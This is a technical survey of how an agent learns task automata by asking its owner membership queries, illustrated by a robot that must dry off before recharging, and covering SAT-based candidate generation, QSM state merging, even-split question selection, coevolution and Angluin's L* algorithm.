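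The search must include every move that can happen, even those the robot doesn't intend. If wind can push the robot off the ramp and onto the floor while it is still wet, wr becomes possible, and a search on a map that leaves out the wind would miss it.

The environment can also change. If someone builds steps out of the pool, a wet robot can reach the charger without passing the dryer. A robot that kept the two-state machine will now recharge wet without asking, because its earlier search found nothing to ask. That search was correct for the old building but gave the robot no information about what its owner wanted.

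Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that moving a goal can change the task that a fixed reward encodes, whereas an automaton means the same thing in any workspace. The robot loses this advantage if it ignored disagreements between candidates that could not arise in one building when it chose its automaton. Some of the automata they learned had errors that hardly showed in their gridworld.

The robot can keep both candidates and repeat the search whenever its map changes. The search takes little computation, but the owner may not be around to answer then. If the robot is likely to move, it seems better to ask about wr while the owner is available, even though wr cannot happen yet.

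### How a solver produces candidates

The candidates so far have been small enough to build by hand. For larger tasks, researchers often use a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. Roy and colleagues note that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* describes the standard translation in full. The translation begins with a tree of all the labelled traces, including the failures, which the prefix-tree acceptor leaves out. The robot's tree has five nodes, for the empty trace, r, w, wd and wdr. The solver then tries to colour the nodes with k colours, one for each state of the automaton it is looking for, so that nodes with the same colour become the same state.

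The formula has three kinds of variable:

- node v has colour i
- event a leads from state i to state j
- state i accepts

Its constraints give each node exactly one colour and each state exactly one successor per event. A node's colour and the next event must determine the colour of the node that follows. Successful traces must end in accepting states, and all other traces must end in rejecting states.

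With k = 1, the robot's formula has no solution, because the empty trace and r would share a state but require different verdicts. With k = 2, the formula has 10 + 12 + 2 = 24 variables, and any solution describes a two-state machine that fits.

In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer speed up the search by looking for a set of nodes that all conflict with one another. Each of these nodes needs its own colour, so k must be at least the size of the set. For example, once the owner rejects wr, the nodes for the empty trace, w and r all conflict with one another, so the solver can start at three states.

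To get a second candidate, the agent adds a constraint that rules out the first solution and runs the solver again. The new solution may be the same automaton with its states renamed, which would never disagree with the first. The translation therefore includes constraints that number the states in a fixed order, so each automaton appears only once.

When a solver has many solutions, its settings affect which one the agent sees first. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used *dfa-identify*, a Python package on PyPI. It has an option that lists the smallest automata in order of how many transitions leave the state unchanged, starting with the most. Of the 486 three-state automata that fit after the owner rejects wr, only the intended rule has six such transitions and none has more, so this option would list it first.

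### The query loop published with L\*LM

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine the solver and the search for disputes in a short loop:

1. Ask the solver for two of the smallest automata that fit the labelled traces.
2. Draw a random trace on which they differ.
3. Ask whether that trace is a positive example.
4. Add the answer to the labelled traces and start again.

When the loop has used all its allowed questions, it returns one of the smallest automata that fit all the answers. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the loop as a folk method for turning any program that learns from labelled traces into one that asks questions. In their experiments, a language model answered the questions.

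Every definite answer rules out at least one of the two automata, since one accepts the trace and the other rejects it. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* observes that questions of this kind are enough to identify the right member of any finite class. With no limit on states, the class of automata is infinite, so the paper's method searches for the simplest automaton that fits and assumes access to an equivalence query as a final check. The loop has no such check and, according to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, guarantees only that the final automaton is as small as possible.

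This guarantee does not help the robot, because the loop draws both candidates from the eight smallest machines, and all eight accept wr. The loop could narrow the eight to one by asking about rr, rw and rd, but that machine would still accept wr.

The full L\*LM system has two other ways to reach wr. It uses part of its budget on random traces, and it infers further labels from demonstrations. Without helpful demonstrations, a robot would reach wr only if wr happened to be one of the random traces.

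The loop works better once wr has a negative label. The smallest machines then have three states and disagree about both dr and dwr, so the loop can find these disagreements without help. But it cannot raise a question about an ordering that every machine of the current smallest size classifies the same way.

### Making the second candidate disagree

One way to fix this is to have the solver look for a second candidate that rejects an ordering the first accepts, even if the second needs more states. The first candidate can still be a smallest machine.

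Roy and colleagues have already written most of the formula needed for this search. Their method starts from an automaton that accepts everything and repeatedly uses a solver to find one that accepts strictly less, within a fixed limit on states. They use it to tighten a description of successful traces, not to choose questions, but the same constraints would work here.

Part of the formula describes a single trace step by step. At each step, it records the state of both automata and requires some event to take them both to their next states. At the end of the trace, the first automaton must accept and the second must reject. The solver therefore has to find the second automaton and a disputed trace together, and the agent can read the trace from the solution.

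Another part of the formula prevents the second machine from accepting anything that the first rejects. The agent could drop this part, but keeping it allows a smaller formula. Roy and colleagues let the disputed trace have up to n² events for machines with n states. Bordais and Neider point out that a tighter limit exists. Since the first machine accepts every disputed trace here and the second rejects it, 2n − 2 events are enough, or 18 instead of 100 for ten-state machines.

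The robot would need to include its negative traces in the formula, since Roy and colleagues learn from positive ones only. It would also need to compare the two machines only up to the first recharge, so that it doesn't ask about sequences such as rr.

With these additions, the solver finds no suitable second machine with two states. One extra state is enough for it to find several, all of which reject wr, the order the robot was missing. To reject any recharge, a machine needs a state from which r fails, and only the third state is available for this. If water left the machine at its start, the dryer would have to leave it there too, because wdr succeeded, and the machine could never reach the third state before recharging. So water must lead from the start to the third state, and the machine rejects wr.

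If the owner accepts wr, the same reasoning shows that no three-state machine can reject any recharge. A robot that allows only one extra state would stop there. With two extra states, it could find a machine that rejects dr and another that rejects dwr, the two orderings still disputed in the table. The limit on extra states therefore determines which disagreements the robot can find. If the limit is high enough, the second candidate can be the prefix-tree acceptor, and every unseen recharge that the first machine accepts becomes a possible question.

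## How does query-driven state merging question each generalisation?

Query-driven state merging (QSM) starts from the prefix-tree acceptor, which accepts only the known successful traces, and generalises by merging states to get a smaller machine. Before keeping each merge, it compares the merged machine with the current one and queries a person about traces that only the merged machine accepts. It needs no solver to find these two candidate machines.

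Dupont and colleagues designed QSM to help engineers work out what new software should do. The software's future users describe a few example runs, known as scenarios, and then judge further runs that QSM generates. Damas, Lambeau and colleagues published an earlier version in 2005 in *Generating Annotated Behavior Models from End-User Scenarios*. QSM uses only membership queries, because Dupont and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect users to check a whole state machine and supply a counterexample.

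### Good and bad runs of a train

The running example is a train controller that starts and stops the train and opens and closes its doors. If a passenger presses the alarm while the train is moving, the controller must stop the train before it opens the doors. The user begins with three good scenarios and one bad one. In one good scenario, the train starts, a passenger presses the alarm, the alarm reaches the controller, and the controller makes an emergency stop and opens the doors. In the bad scenario, the controller starts the train and then opens the doors.

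A good scenario here is a run that may happen, so every beginning of one is also good, and every state of the machine accepts. The machine rejects a run only when the next event has no transition from the current state. By contrast, the robot's machines accept only after a recharge, so wdr is a success but w is not. Dupont and colleagues note that their algorithm would also work for tasks like the robot's.

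### From the tree to a smaller machine

QSM works as follows:

1. Build the prefix tree from the good scenarios and number its states, starting with those that the shortest runs reach.
2. Choose a state q and a lower-numbered state q′.
3. Merge them. If the merged state now has two transitions for the same event, merge the states they lead to as well, and repeat until every event has at most one transition from each state.
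4. If the new machine accepts a bad scenario, discard it and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, generate traces that the new machine accepts and the current one rejects, and ask the user about them.
6. If the user accepts them all, keep the new machine and return to step 2. If the user rejects one, add it to the bad scenarios and start again from step 1 with all the answers so far.

The algorithm stops when it has no more pairs to try.

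Merging states can add traces to the accepted set but cannot remove any. If the current machine accepts a trace, the trace follows a path of transitions to an accepting state. Merging groups the states on that path but keeps every transition between them, and a merged state accepts if any of its members did, so the same events still lead to acceptance. In symbols, L(A) ⊆ L(A/π), where L(A) is the set of traces accepted by the current machine A, π is a grouping of its states, and A/π is the machine with each group merged into one state.

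Merging can add new traces because a run can enter the merged state by a path that led to one of the original states and leave by a transition that belonged to another. The extra merges in step 3 can add more, unlike the textbook method for making a machine deterministic, which leaves the set of accepted traces unchanged.

Every question in QSM concerns a trace that the current machine rejects. It makes sense to discard a machine as soon as it accepts a bad scenario, since no later merge could make it reject that scenario.

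### May the train start again?

At one point in the train example, QSM proposes merging state 3 of the tree with the initial state, state 0. Both have a transition for starting the train, so QSM also merges the two states that these transitions lead to, and continues down the branch. In the scenarios, the train starts, stops and starts again from state 3, but never from the initial state. The merged machine would allow this sequence from the initial state too, so QSM asks the user whether the controller may restart a train that it has started and stopped. According to Damas and colleagues, the user should say yes, which confirms the merge.

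To build each question, QSM takes the shortest run to the lower-numbered state q′ and adds a continuation that the current machine accepts from q. It splits the result where the current machine stops accepting it. Here the known part is "start, stop" and the proposed continuation is "start". A dashed line on the screen separates the two, so the user only has to decide whether the second part may follow the first. QSM shows the continuation to the end of its branch because the extra context makes a mistake easier to spot.

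Another question is whether, after the train has started and a passenger has pressed the alarm, the controller may open the doors in an emergency and then close them. The user should say no, because the train is still moving. QSM then records that the emergency opening, the first event after the line, must not come next.

If the mistake comes later in the continuation, the user can move the line. Suppose the known part is "start" and the continuation is "stop, open doors, start". Stopping and opening the doors are fine, but the train must not leave with its doors open. The user moves the line to just before the last event, and this gives the program a longer good run and the exact event that must not follow it.

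### The examples that rule out a wrong merge

QSM extends an older algorithm, RPNI, which makes every merge that the negative examples allow, without querying a person. RPNI is guaranteed to find the right machine if its data include a *characteristic sample*. The successful traces in such a sample must use every transition of the right machine, and the sample must also distinguish between different states. Let x be the shortest trace to some state, and let y be the shortest trace to any state, extended by one event. If x and y lead to different states, the sample must contain both xu and yu for some continuation u, where one succeeds and the other fails. The number of traces needed grows at most in proportion to |Q|² × |Σ|, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| is the number of events.

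For the robot's drying rule, up to the first recharge, these eleven traces are enough:

- successes: r, dr, wdr and wwdr
- negatives: the empty trace, d, w, wd, ww, wr and wwr

The robot already has five of them and can label d and ww itself, because it has not recharged in either. The owner would need to label the other four, dr, wwdr, wr and wwr, and RPNI would then recover the intended rule.

However, QSM asks about only one of the four. In the robot's prefix tree, it cannot merge the node for r with the start, because the machine would then accept the empty trace. Next it tries merging the node for w with the start. The only successful continuation after w is dr, so it asks about dr, and the owner says yes. It then merges the node for wd with the start without asking a question, because the continuation r already succeeds from the start. The result is the two-state machine, which accepts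 wr.

QSM misses wr because it tests each merge in only one direction. It takes continuations that worked after water and tries them from the start, but not the reverse. Under the drying rule, everything that works for a wet robot also works for a dry one, so the answer to any question QSM could ask about this merge would be yes, however many successful traces the robot had collected.

*Reverse Engineering State Machines by Interactive Grammar Inference* (Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2007) changed how the questions are made. Alsaeedi (2016) explains in *Improving Software Model Inference by Combining State Merging and Markov Models* that the new questions use continuations from the merged machine instead of the current one. In his text-editor example, the original method produces only a question about loading a file and saving it straight away. The changed method also produces one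 about loading, editing, closing and loading again, which the recorded runs contain only without the edit. The same change would lead the robot to ask about wr.

A parallel search of the current and merged machines would also find wr, provided that, before keeping the merge, the robot asked about both of the shortest sequences on which the two machines disagree.

### Which states to merge first

The order of merges greatly affects the number of questions. The original RPNI algorithm tries the lowest-numbered states first and treats a merge as plausible unless a known example rules it out. With few scenarios, many of these merges are wrong, and the user has to reject them one by one.

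Another strategy, *blue-fringe*, compares the available merges before it asks anything. It keeps a set of settled states, coloured red, and looks at the states one event away from them, coloured blue. If a blue state cannot merge with any red state, it becomes red without a question. Otherwise, the program scores each possible merge by how many states with matching labels it would combine, and tries the highest-scoring merge first.

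In the small train example, the original order led to 20 questions, of which the user should reject 17. Blue-fringe reached the same machine with three questions, one of which the user should reject. Its questions may also be easier to understand than those from the original order, which included one about an alarm that reached the controller although nobody had pressed the button.

Blue-fringe doesn't help the robot. With five traces, it makes the same merges as the original order, queries dr, and ends with the machine that accepts wr.

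An engineer can also set a minimum score for a merge, which makes the program more cautious, so it asks fewer questions. Lambeau (2011), in *Synthesizing Multi-View Models of Software Systems*, used such a setting for a pump that removes water from a mine. The program asked only one question, but its machine left out some legitimate behaviour. Lambeau added another scenario, then inspected the new machine and found that one transition was still missing. Damas and colleagues intended an analyst, not the end user, to do this checking, so the number of questions does not measure all the human work.

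### Using domain knowledge to save questions

Users and engineers often know general facts that would settle many questions at once. QSM can use a *fluent*, which is a fact that some events make true and others make false. For example, "the train's doors are closed" is true at first, becomes false when the controller opens them, and becomes true again when it closes them. At each node of the tree, the program works out whether the doors are closed, and it never merges a node where they are closed with one where they are open. It uses a known model of an outside component, such as the alarm sensor, in much the same way.

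A goal such as "the doors stay closed while the train is moving" excludes infinitely many bad runs. QSM turns the goal into a small state machine that detects violations, and merges two nodes only if they correspond to the same state of that machine.

The robot could use a fluent for being wet, which water makes true and the dryer makes false. QSM then cannot merge the start with the node for w. It asks no questions and returns a machine that accepts r, wdr, wdwdr and so on, and rejects wr. But this machine also rejects dr and wwdr, because merging can only recombine transitions that occur in the recorded successes, none of which includes a dry robot using the dryer or a wet robot entering more water. Like the safety formula of Watanabe and colleagues, the fluent helps only if somebody has already thought of wetness.

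Damas, Lambeau and van Lamsweerde, in *Scenarios, Goals, and State Machines*, added a way to collect such knowledge during questioning. When users reject a run, they can press a button marked "No, why?" and state the goal that the run breaks. The program then skips any question that this goal would answer. Someone must be able to write the goal as a logical formula, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their techniques may need an analyst's help.

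A reason is also useful because a plain no can be ambiguous. Lambeau's one question about the mine pump was whether the controller, after switching the pump off because of methane, could switch it on when the water became high again. He gives two reasons for answering no. The methane is still at a critical level, so running the pump would be dangerous. The run is also impossible, because the sensor cannot report high water twice without reporting low water in between. QSM records the same bad scenario in either case. The difference would matter for a robot that might move to another building.

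The program can also propose general rules for the user to check. In Lambeau's session, it inferred from the scenarios that the water was high whenever methane was critical. He rejected the rule because methane and water levels are independent, and he added a scenario with critical methane and low water, a kind of situation the earlier scenarios had left out.

### How many questions QSM asks

Dupont and colleagues tested QSM on the mine pump, a larger version of the train system and a telephone system. A program with access to the correct machine answered every question in place of a user.

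| System | States in the right machine | Initial scenarios | Questions in the original order | Questions with blue-fringe | Questions with blue-fringe and domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 10 | 3 | 31 (wrong machine) | 5 | 1 |
| Train | 17 | 3 | 87 | 10 | 5 |
| Telephone | 23 | 10 | 177 (wrong machine) | 23 | 10 |

Almost all the questions that domain knowledge removed were ones the user would have rejected. Rejected questions fell from four to none for the mine pump, from five to none for the train, and from 17 to three for the telephone. The number of accepted questions stayed the same for two systems and rose from six to seven for the telephone. This is expected because a fluent or a goal can forbid a merge but cannot confirm one.

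The amount of knowledge needed varies. One fluent removed three of the four rejected questions for the mine pump, but it took all five of the train's fluents to remove its five rejected questions.

QSM would probably perform less well in practice than these numbers suggest. The researchers prepared the initial scenarios so that the right machine could be learned under at least one setting, and they used the tool to find missing scenarios. A user who began with a few examples from memory would probably have to add more during learning.

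The telephone result is also uncertain. Dupont and colleagues report that blue-fringe found the right machine without domain knowledge after 23 questions, but in 2006 Damas and colleagues reported 24 questions and a wrong machine. The 2006 experiment started with one fewer bad scenario, which might explain the difference, but Lambeau lists the same number of scenarios as Dupont and colleagues and still reports the wrong machine. All three agree that the program finds the right machine when it has enough domain knowledge.

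A comparison in the 2005 paper suggests how much work a well-chosen question can save the user. An earlier tool asked four questions about an alarm clock and then produced a machine that accepted too much. The user had to notice this, supply a counterexample and answer three more questions. Starting from the same scenario, the tool of Damas and colleagues asked one question, which presented that counterexample for the user to reject. But its machine was still incomplete until the researchers added a second good scenario.

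### Larger machines and later tests

To test QSM on larger tasks, Dupont and colleagues generated random machines with about 20 to 200 states and two kinds of event. They trained each algorithm on labelled traces and tested it on others. With 200 states and 600 training traces, QSM with blue-fringe classified 95% of the test traces correctly, compared with 67% for blue-fringe without questions. QSM in the original order also did better than blue-fringe without questions.

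The comparison shows that questions help, but QSM had more labels to learn from, since every answer became a training example. The experiment doesn't show whether its questions were better than asking about the same number of randomly chosen traces. The answers again came from a program with access to the correct machine.

Computing time was not much of an obstacle. QSM with blue-fringe took about ten times as long as blue-fringe alone in the 200-state case, but in the three case studies the longest wait between questions was 40 milliseconds.

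The user's time is a bigger problem. In 2005, Damas and colleagues warned that web applications might produce too many questions because they have many more states. A year later, they reported that this had happened in their own work on web applications, though they gave no counts. The excess of questions was their main reason for adding domain knowledge.

Alsaeedi later tested QSM on random machines with 10, 20 and 30 states, giving it only three or five successful traces and no negative ones. QSM did not reliably recover the right machine, even though three traces covered about 80% of the transitions. It generated hundreds or thousands of questions for the larger machines. He treats the questions as tests to run on existing software, so a large number is less of a problem than it would be if a person had to answer them.

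Alsaeedi then developed two variants. The first asks more questions to catch bad merges and learns more accurate machines. The second uses short sequences of events in the recorded traces to predict which events can follow one another, and it asks far fewer questions than the first with very little loss of accuracy. Such predictions would be riskier for the robot. In its recorded traces, r follows d once and never follows w, but this may only be because the robot has not yet tried r after w.

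## Which disputed ordering should be asked about first, and when can questions stop?

An agent that can find one disputed ordering can usually find many, but its owner will answer only a limited number of questions. The standard rule is to ask about the trace that divides the remaining candidate automata most evenly. This keeps the number of questions low, but it doesn't account for which mistakes do harm, and it is no help when every available question divides the candidates very unevenly.

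### Splitting the candidates evenly

Suppose eight candidates are equally likely and exactly one is right. If four accept a trace and four reject it, either answer leaves four. If only one accepts it, there is a 1/8 chance that one candidate remains and a 7/8 chance that seven do, for an average of 6.25.

Information theory expresses the same difference in bits. If the answer is yes with probability p, it provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.

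| Split | Information | Candidates left on average | Candidates left at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | 1 bit | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.95 bits | 4.25 | 5 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.81 bits | 5 | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.54 bits | 6.25 | 7 |

Three questions are enough to identify the right candidate out of eight if each question splits the remaining candidates evenly. Singling out one candidate per question takes an average of 4.4 questions and at worst seven.

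*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the rule of choosing the question that splits the candidates most evenly, called generalized binary search. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Mussmann, 2018) notes that for yes-or-no questions, the most even split also gives the greatest information gain. No method can always identify one of N candidates in fewer than log₂ N such questions. Finding the best possible order of questions is NP-complete, so programs usually pick one question at a time.

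An even split doesn't always exist, but Nowak gives a condition that guarantees nearly even ones until few candidates remain. Suppose most candidates accept one trace and most reject another, and a chain of traces connects the two, with only a few candidates changing their verdict at each step. Some trace in the chain must then split the candidates about evenly. If this condition holds and the available questions are balanced enough overall, the rule needs at most a constant multiple of log N questions.

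The robot's own candidates show how the rule works. If it allows three states and assumes that nothing counts as success before a recharge, its five traces leave five ways of judging the first recharge:

| Candidate rule | wr | dr | wwr | dwr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every recharge succeeds | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| A wet robot must dry off (the intended rule) | reject | accept | reject | reject |
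| The same, but more water makes a wet robot dry | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| The same as the intended rule, but the dryer makes a dry robot wet | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| The number of earlier events must be even | reject | reject | accept | accept |

If these are equally likely, asking about dr, wwr or dwr splits them three to two and gives 0.97 bits of information. Asking about wr splits them one to four and gives 0.72 bits, so the rule would put it last.

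With a strict owner, this order takes only two questions. The owner says yes to dr and no to wwr, and only the intended rule remains. Starting with wr would have taken three questions. However, the robot now rejects wr without having asked about it, because no three-state machine accepts wr and rejects wwr. An owner who tolerated one splash but not two would have given the same two answers, and the robot would wrongly refuse wr.

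### When the lopsided question matters more

The even-split rule can favour questions about traces that cannot happen. Before anyone has labelled wr, the robot could ask about rr, rw and rd, which are perfect questions under this rule because each splits the eight smallest machines four to four. None of the three traces can happen, and the machine that survives these questions still accepts wr.

Asking about the most evenly split ordering can also leave a more dangerous mistake unchecked. Suppose seven of eight candidates accept wr and one rejects it, while they split four to four on dr. If the robot asks only about dr and then follows the majority, it will still accept wr, and the chance that this is wrong is still one in eight on average. A mistake about dr causes a detour, but a mistake about wr could destroy the robot. Asking about wr removes that risk, even though the most likely answer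 eliminates only one candidate. Whether this is worth a question depends on how bad the damage would be and how much of a burden answering is.

The split between candidates also depends on whether the agent counts machines or behaviours. Each of the four rules in the table that reject wr corresponds to 54 three-state machines, ignoring state names, and these machines differ from one another only after the first recharge. An agent that counts machines can mistake a large group of duplicates for an even split. If it samples its candidates from a solver, the split depends on which duplicates the solver returns.

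### Evolving candidates and questions together

An agent may have far too many candidate automata to list. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, keep a small, changing set of candidates and search for traces on which they disagree. They credit the idea of testing where learners disagree to query by committee, a 1992 method. That method left open how to produce the learners and the tests, so Bongard and Lipson evolve both.

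Their program starts with one random trace, which the target automaton labels. It then alternates between two phases:

1. It evolves candidate automata in two separate populations. An automaton's fitness is the share of labelled traces that it classifies correctly, and ties go to the one that uses fewer states.
2. It takes the best automaton from each population and evolves traces to divide the two. The target labels the best trace, and the program returns to the first phase.

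The fitness of a trace is 1 − 2|0.5 − a/k|, where a of the k candidates accept it. Fitness is 1 when the candidates split evenly and 0 when they all agree. With eight candidates, a one-to-seven split would score 0.25. But Bongard and Lipson used only two candidates, so every trace scored either 0 or 1, and the search had no intermediate scores to guide it. They expected more populations to improve the search.

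They tested the method on 3,720 random target automata with about 4, 8, 16 or 32 states and two kinds of event. They compared it with three other methods that received the same number of labels, from 2 for the smallest targets to 3,276 for the largest. The first was evidence-driven state merging, which picks merges by a score much as blue-fringe does. The second was an evolutionary method by Lucas and Reynolds, and the third was their own program, changed to ask about random traces.

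The active program did best on the four-state targets. It was about level with Lucas and Reynolds's method at 8 and 16 states, and with state merging at 32. The version with random traces did poorly on everything above four states. The two versions differed only in how they chose questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice. The QSM experiments did not isolate this effect.

The advantage was clearest for automata that accept very few traces, or very many. In one well-known test language, only 2.4% of traces are positive, so a learner would need about 4,167 random questions to collect 100 positive examples. Given 204 labels from an eight-state target that gave one of its two verdicts only 10% of the time, the active program classified 93% of the remaining traces correctly, against 62% for state merging. Bongard and Lipson explain that when two fairly accurate candidates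 disagree about a trace, one of them predicts the rarer verdict, and that prediction is often right. This is encouraging for the robot, which would seldom produce a wet recharge by wandering at random.

But the method might still miss wr. Both populations favour small automata, so with the robot's five traces both would probably converge on two-state machines, which all accept wr. The method also needs many labels. For 32-state targets, the program found a perfect model only when it had at least 1,146 labels. No person could supply them instantly and without error, as the target automaton did.

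### Questions to an expert's policy

Shehab and colleagues (2026) use even splits to learn a reward machine from an expert's behaviour. The learner has no access to rewards or events, but it has the expert's history policy, which gives the probability of each action in the current position after any sequence of earlier positions. If the expert would act differently in the same position after two histories, the reward machine must be in different states after those histories. A solver then searches for machines, and assignments of events to places, that meet this requirement for every such pair of histories.

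The sufficient depth, |S| × u_max², is 16 × 4² = 256 steps for a grid with 16 positions (|S|) and a machine with at most four states (u_max). The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. One experiment already had 382,000 histories of up to nine steps, and 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to distinguish.

The active method avoids listing them all:

1. Use every history up to a short starting length, and have the solver list machines that fit.
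2. Sample some of these machines.
3. Search at random for pairs of histories that are one step longer, end in the same position, and lead to the same state in some sampled machine.
4. Score each pair by how evenly it divides the sample.
5. Look up the expert's policy for the 250 highest-scoring pairs. If the expert's actions differ after the two histories, add the pair as a constraint.
6. Run the solver again and repeat with longer histories, until the remaining machines differ only in the names of states and events.

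Suppose a machine reaches state u after history τ and state u′ after history τ′. The score for the pair of histories is quality(τ, τ′) = min(number of machines with u = u′, number of machines with u ≠ u′). In a sample of 100 machines, a pair that divides them 50 to 50 scores 50, and one that divides them 90 to 10 scores 10.

A high score is less useful here than an even split is in a membership query. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, every machine that put them in the same state is wrong, which eliminates half the candidates when the split is even. If the expert acts the same, the learner can't rule out any machine, because two different states of a machine may call for the same actions.

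Shehab and colleagues tried the method on two tasks in a four-by-four grid, where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. In *pick_n_drop*, the robot travels back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. More than 150,000 solutions fitted the histories of up to three steps, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. The active method reached the right machine by length 12 in all 15 trials with samples of 100 machines, but took until length 18 with samples of 50. Randomly chosen pairs produced no useful constraint even at length 20.

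In *patrolABCD*, the robot visits four rooms in a fixed order. Histories of up to six steps left 1,152 solutions, of which 36 were the right machine under different names. By length 13, the active method had narrowed them to those 36 in 29 of 30 trials when it sampled 200 machines, and in 25 of 30 when it sampled 100. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 solutions on average.

The saving in memory was large, as the figures for *patrolABCD* show:

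| | Every history | Active method |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs to keep apart | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the pairs | 27 seconds | 1,128 seconds |
| Time in the solver | 7,159 seconds | 2,417 seconds |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The active method spent much longer choosing its pairs but took about half as long overall. It spent 2,350 seconds of its solver time on the initial problem with six-step histories, so the later questions added little solver time.

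No person answered these questions. The learner looked up the exact action probabilities of an expert whose policy was already available. Going from length 6 to length 13 with 250 pairs at each step takes up to 1,750 lookups, each comparing the expert's behaviour after two long histories. An owner could not state such probabilities reliably even once. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating the policy from recorded behaviour, but then the learner can compare only histories the expert has produced, or wait for new ones. The experiments therefore show that well-chosen questions save computation, but do not measure how much of a person's time they would save.

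### How much the order of questions matters

In a recent experiment, the order of questions made little difference to a learner that kept asking until it had settled every dispute. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, learn rules such as "every pickup is followed later by a delivery". Each rule is a logical formula with an equivalent task automaton. The learner compares its current hypothesis with a rival formula that also fits the data, then asks a simulated teacher to label a trace on which the two disagree.

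The experiments covered 36 target rules, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in simulated environments. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found an equivalent of the target in all 180 runs for each of the four question orders reported. With arbitrary traces, it needed an average of 15.7 labels if it preferred even splits and 16.2 if it took the smallest rivals first. Both figures include ten random traces at the start, which had probably removed most of the candidates. The test was also narrow, because the even-split order considered only one dividing trace for each rival instead of searching all traces for the most even split.

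The order mattered much more when the learner compared its hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals. With arbitrary traces, it found the target in all 100 runs if it preferred even splits, but in only 64 if it started with the rivals whose behaviour was most similar. In the environments, the even-split order succeeded in 64 of 80 runs and the others in 40 or 41. The learner failed because all three shortlisted rivals were equivalent to its hypothesis, so it found nothing to ask and stopped, although lower-ranked rivals still disagreed with the hypothesis.

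### When no question splits the candidates

For some tasks, every available question splits the candidates very unevenly. Suppose a machine starts only if someone performs one particular sequence of n events, and there are k kinds of event, so kⁿ sequences are possible. A membership query about one of them separates it from the other kⁿ − 1, and a query about any other trace rules out no candidates.

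Angluin uses an imaginary adversary to show that no strategy avoids the worst case. The adversary answers no as long as at least two sequences remain, without choosing the right one in advance. Each no eliminates at most one sequence, so with k events and sequences of length n, the agent may need kⁿ − 1 questions. With three events, that is 3⁵ − 1 = 242 questions for sequences of length five and 59,048 for length ten. At length five, the agent needs about 122 questions on average. The first question yields about 0.04 bits, whereas identifying the sequence takes 7.9.

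Knowing that the automaton is small doesn't solve this problem. An automaton that accepts just one sequence of length n needs n + 2 states (seven for length five), with n + 1 for the stages of progress and one for failure.

### How L\* uses counterexamples

Angluin's L\* algorithm avoids the long search by adding equivalence queries. As Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) explain in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, L\* keeps a table with a row for each sequence of events so far and a column for each possible continuation. Each cell holds the teacher's verdict on that sequence followed by that continuation. Rows with the same verdicts become one state.

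The table is ready when two conditions hold. Adding any event to a sequence that represents a state must give a row that matches an existing state. If two sequences have matching rows, their rows must still match after the same event is added to both. If either condition fails, L\* adds a row or a column and asks the membership queries needed to fill it. Once the table is ready, L\* builds an automaton and asks the teacher whether it is correct. If the teacher gives a counterexample, L\* adds it and all its prefixes as rows.

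In the robot's case, L\* begins with one column, for no continuation. Only sequences that contain a successful recharge have a positive verdict, so the table has two kinds of row, and L\* builds the two-state machine without having asked about wr. The strict owner replies with wr as a counterexample. The rows for "nothing" and "water" had looked the same, but r succeeds after one and fails after the other. L\* therefore adds r as a column:

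| Events so far | No continuation | Then r |
|---|---|---|
| none | reject | accept |
| d | reject | accept |
| wd | reject | accept |
| w | reject | reject |
| ww | reject | reject |

The first three rows form the *dry* state and the last two form *wet*. Together with *done*, they make the three-state machine. The robot needed only two new labels, for dr and wwr, apart from those for sequences that continue after a recharge, which cannot occur. But the owner also had to examine two automata, find what was wrong with the first, and confirm that the second was right.

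For the machine with a secret sequence, L\* first proposes an automaton that rejects everything. The only possible counterexample is the right sequence, so the teacher reveals it. From there, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. L\* is efficient because the teacher does the hardest part of the search by supplying counterexamples. Angluin proves that the worst case remains exponential if the teacher rejects wrong automata without giving any.

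People can seldom answer equivalence queries. Angluin wrote that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to them from an expert in the task. Hsiung and colleagues write that exact equivalence queries may be infeasible if the learner and the teacher have no common way to represent the automaton. A wrong yes is especially harmful because it ends the learning. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, L\* needed only 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries on a test task, but a simulated oracle answered them.

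The usual substitute is to test the proposed automaton on random traces. If P independent traces all receive the right verdict, the automaton's error rate on such traces is at most about 3/P with 95% confidence, so 60 tests give a limit of 5%. Roy and Huang ran this check on the wrong hypotheses that their three-rival learner had produced. With arbitrary traces, 60 tests detected all 44 failures. In the environments, 60 tests detected only 3 of 135, and 300 tests detected 21. The undetected hypotheses gave a wrong verdict on at most 0.2% of random episodes. If a robot went straight from water to the charger in one episode out of 500, 60 random tests would miss that ordering 89% of the time.

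### When to stop

An agent might stop asking when only one candidate automaton is left, when all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy, when none of the orderings still in dispute can occur, or when it has asked as many questions as it is allowed.

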